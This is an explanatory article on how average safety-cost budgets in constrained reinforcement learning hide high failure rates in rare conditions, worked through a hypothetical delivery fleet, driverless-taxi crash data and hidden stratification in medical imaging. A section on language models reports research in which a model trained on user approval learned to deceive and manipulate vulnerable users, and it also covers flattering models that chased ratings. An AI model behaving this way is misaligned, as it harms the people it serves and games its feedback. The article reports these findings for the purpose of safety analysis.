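# Average safety-cost budgets and the risk they hide in rare operating conditions

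## What an average cost budget promises and what it leaves out

A safety-cost budget limits the harm that an automated system may do while it works. In machine learning, the limit usually applies to an average. Engineers assign a number, the cost, to each unsafe event, add up the costs over one complete run of the task, and require the expected total to stay at or below a limit set in advance. Researchers train robots, language models and building controllers under such budgets. A system can stay within its budget and still fail very often in a rare condition, such as rain at night, if it fails rarely enough the rest of the time.

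### The constrained decision process

These budgets come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions work well. The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state and chooses an action using a *policy*, a learned rule that maps states to actions. The environment then returns a number called the reward and moves to a new state, with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. One complete run of the task, such as a trip, a delivery or a conversation, is an *episode*.

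A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, the cost, which is zero when nothing unsafe happens and positive when something does. Write R for the total reward of an episode, C for its total cost and d for the budget. The rule is then:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, the long-run average over all the policy's episodes. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take the model from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman and set out seven ways of writing the safety requirement. They count the average-cost budget among the most popular and attribute this largely to convenience. Cost adds up over an episode just as reward does, so a training algorithm can weight the cost, combine it with reward into a single score and otherwise proceed as before. Wachi and colleagues note that stricter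 rules, such as requiring every episode to stay within the budget with probability 1, usually give more safety and less reward.

The meaning of a budget depends on what the cost counts. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) evaluates simulated robot tasks in which an episode can last 1,000 steps, every step that breaks a safety rule adds to the cost, and the budget is 25. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) assigns a cost of 1 to a violation and ends the episode there. The expected cost can then be read as a probability of failure, which makes the threshold much easier to choose. Strictly, it is a discounted probability, because the formula gives later failures less weight. The running example in the following sections uses an undiscounted cost of 1 if the episode fails and 0 if it does not.

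Under that convention, d = 0.001 allows one failure per thousand episodes, so an operator planning a million episodes should expect at most 1,000 failures. That may be all that matters to an insurer who pays the same sum for each failure. However, the budget limits only the expected cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adopts the same constraint and states that it does not guarantee a cost of at most d on every run, and that checking it requires estimating the expectation from a finite number of runs.

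### Contexts and conditional cost

A *context* is the condition under which a whole episode takes place, such as the weather, the light, the site or the type of user. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to driving, where traffic density and sensor noise stay constant within an episode but change between episodes. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor had formalised the idea earlier, in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), which modelled a website whose visitors behave differently according to age, location and device. They abbreviated their model to CMDP, which also stands for constrained Markov decision process, so a paper about "CMDPs" may concern either.

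The *conditional cost* of a context z is the expected cost of an episode given that context. With p(z) for the share of episodes that take place in z, the average splits up exactly:

E[C] = Σ p(z) × E[C | z], summed over all contexts z

In the standard model, Wachi and colleagues first define the expected cost from each starting state, then average these costs according to how often each starting state occurs. Because the context is part of the starting state, the budget applies only to the average across contexts.

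A hypothetical delivery fleet operates by day, on dry nights and on rainy nights, and its vehicles can drive fast or slowly. Slow driving never fails, while fast driving fails with probability 0.0005 by day, 0.01 on dry nights and 0.03 on rainy nights. The budget allows an average of 0.001 failures per episode. The trained policy drives fast by day, slowly on dry nights, and fast on eleven of twelve rainy nights, where speed earns the most extra reward.

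| Context | Share of episodes | Conditional cost | Contribution to average | Expected failures per 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.00045 | 45 |
| Dry night | 8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rainy night | 2% | 0.0275 | 0.00055 | 55 |
| All | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 100 |

The policy meets its budget exactly. But on rainy nights it fails on about one trip in 36, which is 27.5 times the budget. Those nights make up 2% of the episodes and account for 55% of all failures. Someone who saw only the bottom row could not tell this policy from one that fails once in a thousand trips whatever the weather.

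Real fleets allow a similar breakdown where the data exist. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted the crashes of Waymo's driverless taxis from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. There were 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate was 1.10 in Phoenix, 1.16 in Los Angeles, 1.56 in San Francisco and 3.60 in Austin, where the cars drove only 1.1% of the miles. The unit here is a mile rather than an episode, but the arithmetic is the same. The Austin rate is based on two crashes and could easily be due to chance. The crashes can't be broken down this way by light or weather. Of the 64 crashes, 26 happened in the dark and 2 on wet roads, but Teoh and colleagues had no count of the miles driven in those conditions, which is the denominator a conditional cost needs.

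### How high the cost of one context can go

With costs that cannot be negative, every term in the sum is zero or more, so no single term can exceed the total. If the average is within budget, then for any context z

p(z) × E[C | z] ≤ d, and therefore E[C | z] ≤ d / p(z).

The ceiling on a context's failure rate rises as the context gets rarer. With d = 0.001, a policy can fail at a rate of at most 0.002 in a context that makes up half of all episodes. The ceiling is 0.01 for a context that makes up a tenth of episodes, and 0.001 / 0.02 = 0.05 for the fleet's rainy nights. At a share of one in a thousand, it reaches 1, the highest average a 0/1 cost can have. A policy could then fail every time in that context and still meet the average budget, provided it never failed anywhere else.

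A context can reach d/p only when all the others have zero safety cost. In the fleet, daytime driving uses 0.00045 of the budget, leaving 0.00055. Dividing that by 2% gives 0.0275, which is exactly the rainy-night rate, so the policy uses all of the remaining budget on rainy nights.

The same bound is somewhat reassuring because it also limits how common high-cost contexts can be. Contexts whose conditional cost is at least k times the budget can together make up at most 1/k of episodes, so conditions as bad as the fleet's rainy nights can never make up more than 3.6% of them. How reassuring this is depends on who is in those episodes. Most customers encounter rain occasionally, but if the context is a type of user, the same people face the high rate every time. *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints* (2019) raises this concern about video uploads,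 where a policy under an aggregate reliability limit could make high-quality uploads less reliable while leaving low-quality ones as reliable as before. Its constraint therefore applies to each instance.

A case from November 2026 shows that a good average can coexist with trouble in a rare condition, although it does not fit the bound neatly. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles had found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo also says the freeway incidents caused no injuries or collisions. If so, a cost that counted only injuries would have been zero in the construction zones, and breaking it down by context would not have revealed the problem. To reveal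 it, the cost would also have to count unsafe events that injure nobody.

The bound also fails if costs can be negative, as they are in some language model training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a model to be helpful, subject to a limit on a learned score for harmfulness. It starts from the requirement that every response to every prompt be harmless but, because that is hard to guarantee, limits the expected cost over the distribution of prompts instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) still presents the method in that form. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, where any cost above zero is unsafe. The average is −2.5,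 which is within a budget of zero even though the second answer is unsafe.

With d = 0, the ceiling d/p would be zero for every prompt, so the example violates it. The negative cost of a very harmless answer can offset the positive cost of a harmful one. This also happens outside toy examples. One model that Peng and colleagues later trained had an average cost below the threshold at the outset, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Anyone relying on d/p should first check that the cost cannot fall below zero.

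### Contexts, episodes and time

Averaging can also hide differences unrelated to context, and a remedy for one kind of difference may do little for another.

Episodes within a single context can differ greatly by chance. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has a cost of zero in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within their budget of 25, but one episode in ten reaches four times that budget. They found the same pattern in policies trained on a navigation task with constrained policy optimization, a standard algorithm. The mean cost was 19, while the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. *SteinGate* (2026) also objects that expected-cost limits let a large number of safe runs balance a few catastrophic ones. Measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst share of outcomes, address this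 spread.

The fleet shows why variation in cost between episodes differs from variation between contexts. When each episode has a cost of 0 or 1, the overall failure rate determines the whole distribution of episode costs. Here, one episode in a thousand has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. A fleet with a failure rate of 0.001 in all weather would have the same distribution. No statistic computed from the pooled episode costs could distinguish the two fleets, because the pooled data don't include which episodes took place in the rain.

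Costs can also cancel over time. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, study a supervisor that observes the operating conditions, or context, before each round, picks one of several controllers, and learns as it goes. Many earlier methods keep a running total in which a round below the budget offsets a round above it. If the expected cost alternates between slightly over and equally under the budget, the total never exceeds one small excess, yet the supervisor breaks the budget in half of all rounds. Pandit and colleagues count only the rounds above the budget, so rounds below it no longer offset them. But each round's expected cost is itself an average over contexts, and they point out that even the best policy under such a budget may exceed it in some contexts if it stays below in others. They treat a limit on every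 context as a separate problem.

The same thing can happen within one episode. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a policy can meet a cumulative budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions.

Differences between contexts are the main subject of what follows. Spread between episodes and cancellation over time come in where they bear on it.

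### The same policy under a different mix

The environment in which the system operates determines the shares p(z). Together, these shares make up the *episode distribution*, which safety engineers call the operational profile. The average cost depends on both this distribution and the policy.

Suppose a wet season raises rainy nights from 2% to 10% of the fleet's episodes and days fall from 90% to 82%. The policy does not change, and neither does any conditional cost. The average becomes

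0.82 × 0.0005 + 0.08 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.0275 = 0.00316,

more than three times the budget. It does not take a shift of that size, either. Each percentage point of episodes that moves from day to rainy night adds 0.00027, and since the policy started exactly at its limit, the first such point already puts it 27% over. The error can run in the other direction too. A trial in a dry month, with nights still at 10% of episodes but no rain, would have an expected failure rate of 0.00045, and the fleet would look as if it had more than half its budget to spare.

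The mix of operating conditions does change in practice. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, including 21.1 million in Austin. Austin's share of the total was 7.8%, compared with 1.1% in the period that Teoh and colleagues studied. If each city's crash rate stayed at its 2021–2024 value, weighting the four cities by the newer mileage would raise the average from 1.28 to about 1.46 crashes per million miles. The average can therefore rise by 14% even when every city's rate stays the same. This calculation does not estimate how safely the cars drive now, because the software may have changed and much of the increase comes from Austin's rate, which is based on two crashes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that dividing crashes by miles is not enough for a valid comparison with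 human drivers, because geography and operating conditions also matter.

A budget of 0.001 is therefore incomplete without the distribution over which it averages. The same budget requires different behaviour from the policy under a desert mix of weather than under a coastal one. An operator who also records the conditional cost for each context can recompute the average for any weather forecast, but the result can be inaccurate if the contexts are too broad. If "rainy night" includes both drizzle and storms, its cost of 0.0275 is itself an average, and a stormier winter will change it.

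## How training moves risk into particular conditions

The delivery fleet drives fast on eleven of twelve rainy nights and slowly on every dry night, although a fast trip is three times as likely to fail in the rain as in dry weather. Training produced this pattern because it earns the most reward within the budget.

### Where the budget buys the most reward

*Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Koprulu, Simão et al., 2025) studies the same kind of average budget and assumes that the policy observes the context, so it can act differently in each context.

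In the fleet this leaves three numbers to choose. Write x, y and w for the share of trips on which the fleet drives fast by day, on dry nights and on rainy nights. Slow driving earns nothing extra and never fails, so the optimiser has to

maximise 0.90 × 1 × x + 0.08 × 1 × y + 0.02 × 5 × w

subject to 0.90 × 0.0005 × x + 0.08 × 0.01 × y + 0.02 × 0.03 × w ≤ 0.001.

Driving fast on every trip would use 0.00185, almost twice the budget, so some trips must be slower. Choosing which ones is a fractional knapsack problem, in which you fill a bag of limited capacity with whatever is worth most per unit of space. Here the capacity is the budget, and the optimiser starts with the context that yields the most reward per unit of safety cost.

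| Context | Extra reward per fast trip | Failure probability of a fast trip | Reward per unit of cost | Budget needed to drive fast every time | Share of trips at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 0.0005 | 2,000 | 0.00045 | 100% |
| Rainy night | 5 | 0.03 | 167 | 0.00060 | 92% |
| Dry night | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.00080 | 0% |

The safety-cost budget goes first to fast driving in the daytime. The remainder allows fast driving on 0.00055 / 0.0006, or eleven twelfths, of rainy nights and leaves nothing for dry nights. The extra reward is 0.90 + 0.10 × 11/12 = 0.9917 per episode, the highest possible with this budget.

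A context's share of episodes does not affect its ranking. If a context has share p, extra reward r and failure probability c, fast driving there adds p × r to the reward and p × c to the cost, so the ratio is r / c for any p. An exact solution therefore does not allow more risk in a context just because it is rare. It allows risk where avoiding a failure would give up more reward, which is 167 units per failure on rainy nights compared with 100 on dry nights.

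For example, if a fast trip on a rainy night earned 1 extra instead of 5, with the weather just as rare and just as dangerous, the ratio would drop to 33. Rainy nights would move to the bottom of the list, and the fleet would never drive fast on them. The leftover budget would go to dry nights, when the fleet would drive fast 69% of the time and fail at a rate of 0.0069. Rainy nights would then be the safest of the three contexts.

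A context's share of episodes does affect how much of that context the leftover budget can cover. If rainy nights made up 20% of episodes and days 72%, the leftover budget would allow fast driving on only 11% of rainy nights, and their failure rate would be 0.0032. When rainy nights make up 2% of episodes, it allows fast driving on nearly all of them. Anyone looking for hidden risk should therefore start with the conditions in which careful behaviour gives up the most reward, then identify which of those are rare enough for the budget to cover.

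### One price for every context

A training algorithm does not have this table, because it does not know the probabilities. The usual procedure, as set out in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), turns the constrained problem into one with a penalty:

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

The number λ is the *multiplier*. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ, which tends to rise while the policy is over its budget and fall while it is under.

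The multiplier λ is the reward subtracted for each unit of cost, so a fast trip is worth 1 − 0.0005λ by day, 1 − 0.01λ on a dry night and 5 − 0.03λ on a rainy night. When λ is zero, the fleet drives fast everywhere and exceeds the cost budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 100, driving fast on dry nights is no longer worthwhile. The average cost is then 0.00105, still 5% over budget, so λ keeps rising to 167, where driving fast on rainy nights stops being worthwhile too. The fleet would slow down by day only if λ rose above 2,000.

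At the critical penalty of 166.7, a fast rainy trip has a net value of zero, so the penalty does not determine how many such trips the fleet should make. With a slightly lower penalty, the fleet always drives fast in the rain and goes over budget; with a slightly higher one, it never drives fast in the rain, and the average safety cost falls to 0.00045. Unless the policy learns to randomise, training can swing between these two behaviours, and the fleet drives fast on eleven twelfths of rainy trips only as an average over many updates. An engineer who saves the policy at one moment may get either version.

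*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) shows that the long-run average cost meets the limit if training updates the penalty multiplier from the measured cost and the multiplier grows more slowly than in proportion to the number of updates. The result doesn't bound the number of episodes that break the limit or show that training settles on one policy.

The same multiplier, λ, applies in every context because its update uses only the average cost. A failure in the rain raises λ exactly as much as a failure in sunshine, and the higher λ then discourages fast driving in all weather. The algorithm therefore cannot penalize failures on rainy nights more heavily than other failures. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same objection about individual states, calling single-multiplier methods "fundamentally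 ill-equipped" for limits that must hold in each state. It treats summing the violations of all states under one multiplier as a naive workaround.

*BEE* (2026) trains robots using human corrections and limits how far the robot's action may depart from the corrected one. It replaces the single multiplier on this constraint with a learned function of the state. The learned multiplier stayed near zero in states where the robot's actions already matched the human's corrections and became large in states where they did not, a difference that a single multiplier would average away. The constraint concerns agreement with a person rather than safety cost, but the multiplier works the same way mathematically.

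### Learning from twenty rainy nights

The exact solution assumes known probabilities, but a learning algorithm works from samples, and the share p affects its training even though p cancelled out of the ranking. The average reward and safety cost are sums over contexts weighted by p, so the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the policy, is weighted the same way. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, about 900 are day trips and 20 are rainy nights. If one neural network drives in all conditions, most of each update comes from day trips, where driving faster adds little safety cost, and the learned increase in speed can carry over to the rain.

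Failures are even rarer. At the trained policy's rate of 0.0275, a batch with 20 rainy nights has a 0.9725^20, or 57%, chance of containing no rainy-night failures. In those batches, driving fast in the rain appears to increase reward without adding risk. In the others, even one failure puts the measured rate at 5%, nearly double the true rate. Someone testing a finished policy can hold it fixed and collect more episodes, but a training algorithm changes the policy after each batch, so earlier batches don't measure the current policy's failure rate.

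The multiplier is also noisy. Even when a policy is exactly on budget, the multiplier falls after the 37% of batches that have no failures in any weather and rises after the 26% that have two or more.

Many algorithms smooth out this noise by training a second network to predict the cost of each action. The penalty for an action is then the multiplier times its predicted cost, so if the network predicts zero cost for an unsafe action, no multiplier is high enough to discourage it. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* includes a one-step example in which the multiplier grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe, because the predicted costs give no indication of which action is safer. When the predictor was accurate, the same procedure worked as intended.

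Such a blind spot is especially likely in rare contexts, and an average budget can conceal it. Suppose the fleet's predictor fails to predict the danger of rain but is accurate in the other two contexts. The fleet would drive fast on every rainy night, at a cost of 0.0006. The measured average would push the price up to 2,000, and the fleet would then meet its budget by slowing down on one day trip in nine, while still driving fast on every rainy night.

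The shortage of failures gets worse as a policy becomes safer, which Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call the "safety paradox" in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. The method they study learns a function that estimates, for each state, how soon the policy is likely to break a safety rule, and uses it to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. As the policy gets safer, fewer samples contain a violation and the time to the next violation becomes more variable. Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this raises the upper bound on the function's relative error. In their example, a random walk drifts towards a hazard. If the drift slows enough to halve the frequency of violations, the variance of the time to a violation grows more than eightfold.

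The experiments are better evidence than the upper bound, because a higher bound does not mean that the error is larger. Yang and colleagues ran their method on 14 simulated robot tasks, with and without a second policy that seeks out violations while staying close to the first. Both versions used the same total number of samples. Without the second policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the data in nearly all tasks, and the safety cost still spiked late in training. With the second policy, violating samples were about ten times as common in most tasks, and the estimates were more accurate in the four tasks for which Yang and colleagues show the errors. In one navigation task, the average number of unsafe steps per episode fell from 0.61 to 0.09, while the reward fell only from 26.5 to 25.8.

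Deliberate violations are acceptable only in a simulator, which is where Yang and colleagues intend the method to be used. At best, it only partly solves the problem of rare contexts. The second policy changes what the robot does but not the weather, so the fleet would collect more failures per rainy night, but still only 20 nights in a thousand would be rainy.

Engineers who control the simulator can schedule more rare conditions, but the choice of training contexts also affects safety. Koprulu and colleagues examined a leading method that starts with contexts in which the policy already earns high reward and gradually moves towards the intended mix. In a maze task, it placed most of the early goals inside hazardous areas because it ignored safety cost. Their alternative starts with low-cost contexts, then favours high-reward ones, and finally approaches the intended mix. It had the fewest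 violations during training of the methods they compared.

Oversampling also changes the limit that the budget sets. If the fleet trains on equal numbers of day, dry-night and rainy-night episodes, the ranking of contexts stays the same because the shares cancel. But each rainy-night failure counts far more in the average, and the budget runs out after one rainy night in twelve. Under the real mix, this policy fails at a rate of 0.0025 on rainy nights and uses only half the budget. Its extra reward drops from 0.99 to 0.91. An operator may well prefer that policy, but it solves a stricter problem. The algorithm can use the extra data without the stricter limit only if it weights each episode by how often its context occurs in real use.

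### Contexts the policy cannot recognise or make safe

This assumes that the fleet can tell the three contexts apart. If its sensors registered neither light nor weather, it would have to drive fast equally often in each. The budget would allow it to drive fast on 54% of trips (0.001 / 0.00185). The failure rate would be 0.00027 by day, 0.0054 on dry nights and 0.0162 on rainy nights, so the rate on rainy nights would still be 16 times the budget.

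The policy without full information is still safer in the rain than the policy with full information, which fails there at a rate of 0.0275. It also earns much less extra reward, 0.58 against 0.99. Installing better sensors would therefore raise the reward and, under the same average budget, make rainy nights more dangerous. The fleet could use the new information to drive more carefully in the rain, but the objective rewards it for taking its allowed risk there.

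A different problem arises when no available behaviour can meet the budget. Suppose even slow driving failed on 6% of rainy nights. Those failures alone would average 0.0012, which is above the budget, so the penalty on failures would keep rising. Once it passed 2,000, the fleet would also slow down by day and lose all its extra reward, but it would still fail on 6% of rainy nights.

*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a runaway multiplier in building control. The controller should keep rooms within temperature limits without wasting energy. The permitted amount of violation was zero, but every policy has some expected violation because an episode can start with the room already outside the limits. In all ten runs, the multiplier rose to its ceiling of 100, which was 50 times the largest fixed penalty in the same comparison. The resulting controllers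 violated the limits less than those trained with that fixed penalty but used more energy.

The large multiplier did not remove all the avoidable violations either. A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the building had 4.34 kelvin-hours of violations (degrees outside the limits multiplied by hours), while the two learning algorithms had 7.49 and 12.65. Allowing a small total violation would let the multiplier settle, but this is a weaker requirement than staying within the limits at every step.

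### Language models and users who reward harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) shows that a language model can also identify a small group and behave differently towards it. The paper examines what happens when developers train a chatbot to win its users' approval and some users approve of harmful answers.

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in four settings: therapy-style conversations, booking assistance, advice on whether to try something risky, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid responding as it had in the lowest-rated sixteenth. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

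At first every simulated user was "gameable", meaning harmful behaviour could win the user's approval. Within a few rounds the model learned to encourage drug use and violence, claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and agree with extreme political opinions.

A therapy chatbot's users are unlikely to all be gameable, so Williams and colleagues then reduced the share of gameable users to as little as 2%. Background notes described these users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged the gameable users' harmful habits and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This targeting showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

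The fleet calculation explains why 2% is enough. A harmful answer earns more approval from a gameable user however many such users there are, so a model that can recognise them maximises its reward by treating them differently. The selection of examples may have helped too, since 2% of conversations could make up to a third of the top sixteenth. The experiment did not test a safety budget, as its training objective did not penalise harm and only the model's earlier safety training discouraged it. But it does show that a model can discover by itself the context in which harm increases its reward. If harm stays within 2% of conversations, a safety cost of 1 per harmful conversation can't average more than 0.02.

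The model learned to target gameable users even when its notes did not call them "gullible". In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour (red for gameable users, blue for the rest), and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the opening information was identical for both groups, the model had to infer the user's type from the conversation and often got it wrong. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. As with the fleet's missing sensors, poor information spread the risk to people who would otherwise have avoided it.

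Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of mitigation. The first mixed standard safety-training data into every round. This improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. The second used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The benchmarks for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the problem. When 2% of the therapy users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original.

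The users were simulated and the models are far behind today's, but later evidence from real users bears on parts of the finding. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's admission that the changes weakened its main reward signal. This confirms that approval ratings can push a deployed model towards harmful answers, but it is not evidence of targeting, since OpenAI described a general shift in the model's behaviour.

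In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to earn "Love" reactions, which users attach to about 0.1% of messages, often in conversations about companionship or personal writing. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety fixed and raised the weight on Love. In live tests, the highest weight increased Love reactions by 28%, while helpfulness and safety scores fell. The model also learned to collect reactions by ending with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A fixed safety weight stays the same in every conversation and, unlike a multiplier, doesn't rise when safety gets worse.

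Reward models can also be influenced by context. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing a production chatbot, reports that the ratio of positive to negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings well from the type of conversation rather than from the quality of the answer. The developers judged these models unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate answers.

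*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of real conversations, covers 1.5 million exchanges with the chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. An automated classifier checked each conversation for the potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions. The potential for distorted beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe user vulnerability. The risk varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

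In a separate sample of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. They were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice in ways that did not fit their own values, and these users often expressed regret. Users therefore seem to give harmful conversations lower ratings mainly when they notice the harm.

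These figures support the 2024 experiment's assumptions that the vulnerable group is small and that users often approve of answers that may harm them. They don't show that training taught Claude to single anyone out. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind developers use in training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite harmful answers. Choosing the answer it scored highest out of as many as 32 did not much change how often harmful answers appeared, so on those prompts the reward model neither encouraged the harm nor would have corrected it.

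## Choosing which conditions to separate

An operator can discover the fleet's failure rate of 0.0275 on rainy nights only by counting rainy nights separately. Someone therefore has to divide episodes into *strata*, groups with similar contexts, ideally before setting limits or running tests. An analyst who tries many divisions afterwards will find some group with a bad rate by chance, and a developer who wants a good result can choose a division that produces one.

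### Hazards and published taxonomies

The obvious conditions to separate are those where engineers already expect trouble because of past incidents, near misses or a known sensor weakness. Engineers can also use the fleet's reward calculation to find conditions where careful behaviour loses the most reward. Rainy nights meet both criteria.

A published taxonomy helps to catch conditions that the engineers forgot. ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, provides one for automated driving in its standard ISO 34503. Developers use it to describe the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they designed a system to drive. The taxonomy has three branches:

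- Scenery covers road types, surfaces, junctions and temporary structures.
- Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

Construction zones, where Waymo's cars had problems in 2026, would fall under temporary structures. Engineers thinking mainly about weather could easily miss that category.

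The 2023 edition of the ISO standard is still current. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), the successor to a British taxonomy that contributed to the standard, gives guidance on applying it. ASAM (2025), an industry standards association, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format that lets engineers describe operating conditions and test scenarios in the same language.

ISO distinguishes the design domain from the *target operational domain*, the conditions in which people will expect the system to work. It acknowledges that no practical definition of the design domain will cover everything that occurs in the target operational domain. An operator should therefore keep a stratum for episodes that fit no listed condition and investigate if it grows. The standard leaves the level of detail to its users and does not cover monitoring of conditions, so the operator has to decide how finely to divide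 the list and find out how often each condition occurs.

For a system that talks to people, the natural starting points are who the user is and what the conversation is about. Sharma and colleagues found that the topic can matter a great deal when they compared Claude's conversations about relationships with those about software development. Groups can matter as much to software that judges what people write. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tested classifiers that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by which of eight demographic identities each comment mentioned. A classifier with standard training was right 92.6% of the time on average but only 57.4% in its worst group.

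Those 16 groups overlap, since one comment can mention both women and Muslims. Overlapping groups are fine for spotting problems, but their shares add up to more than 100%, so an operator can't use them to recompute the average when the mix of conditions changes. That calculation needs strata in which each episode appears exactly once.

### How finely to divide

A coarse stratum is itself an average. If the fleet's operator merges dry and rainy nights into "night", the new stratum has a failure rate of

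(0.08 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.0275) / 0.10 = 0.0055,

and the 0.0275 disappears from view. The ceiling d/p applies again within a stratum: if the stratum fails at rate c, a condition that makes up a share s of it can fail at a rate of up to c/s. Rain falls on a fifth of the fleet's nights, so the ceiling is 0.0055 / 0.2 = 0.0275, which is also the true rate.

Dividing conditions more finely soon leaves too little data in each cell. Five attributes with four values each give 4^5 = 1,024 cells. If 100,000 episodes were spread evenly across them, each cell would hold about 98, with 0.1 expected failures at a failure rate of 0.001. Real conditions are far less even. Suppose the four values of each attribute occur in 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% of episodes, independently of the other attributes. The most common cell would then hold almost 17,000 episodes, while 667 of the 1,024 cells would have fewer than ten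 expected episodes each. A confidence bound on a failure rate from ten episodes is too wide to be useful.

Looking at one attribute at a time avoids empty cells but can understate the risk from an interaction, where two conditions are dangerous only together. Suppose a fifth of the fleet's daytime trips are rainy too, and rain makes no difference by day. The failure rate is then 0.0055 for all nights and 0.0032 for all rainy trips. Both rates exceed the budget and should prompt a closer look, but they are far below the rate for rain at night.

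Examining pairs of values is a workable compromise. Five attributes with four values each have 20 single values and 160 pairs, and an average pair covers one-sixteenth of the episodes. Combinations of three or more values need their own stratum only if there is a specific reason to suspect them. Storing raw measurements, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour, also helps because the analyst can then change the boundaries between conditions without collecting the data again.

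### Groups that nobody labelled

Even a careful list of conditions can omit the one that matters. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC, the probability that it scores a random image showing a collapsed lung above a random image without one, was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

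Of the collapsed lungs in the test set, 80% had a drain, so the average mainly reflected results for patients already receiving treatment. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis. The original labels did not include drains, so breaking down the results by those labels could not have revealed the gap.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subgroups *hidden stratification*. Experts can list more subgroups in advance, but they will omit those they don't know about. They can also review errors, as the radiologist did, but may overlook a rare pattern. The third option is to let an algorithm group the images. The team used k-means, a simple clustering method, to group images by the model's internal representation of them, then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster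 and 84% in the low-error one. On bone X-rays, the same procedure barely separated the known subgroups.

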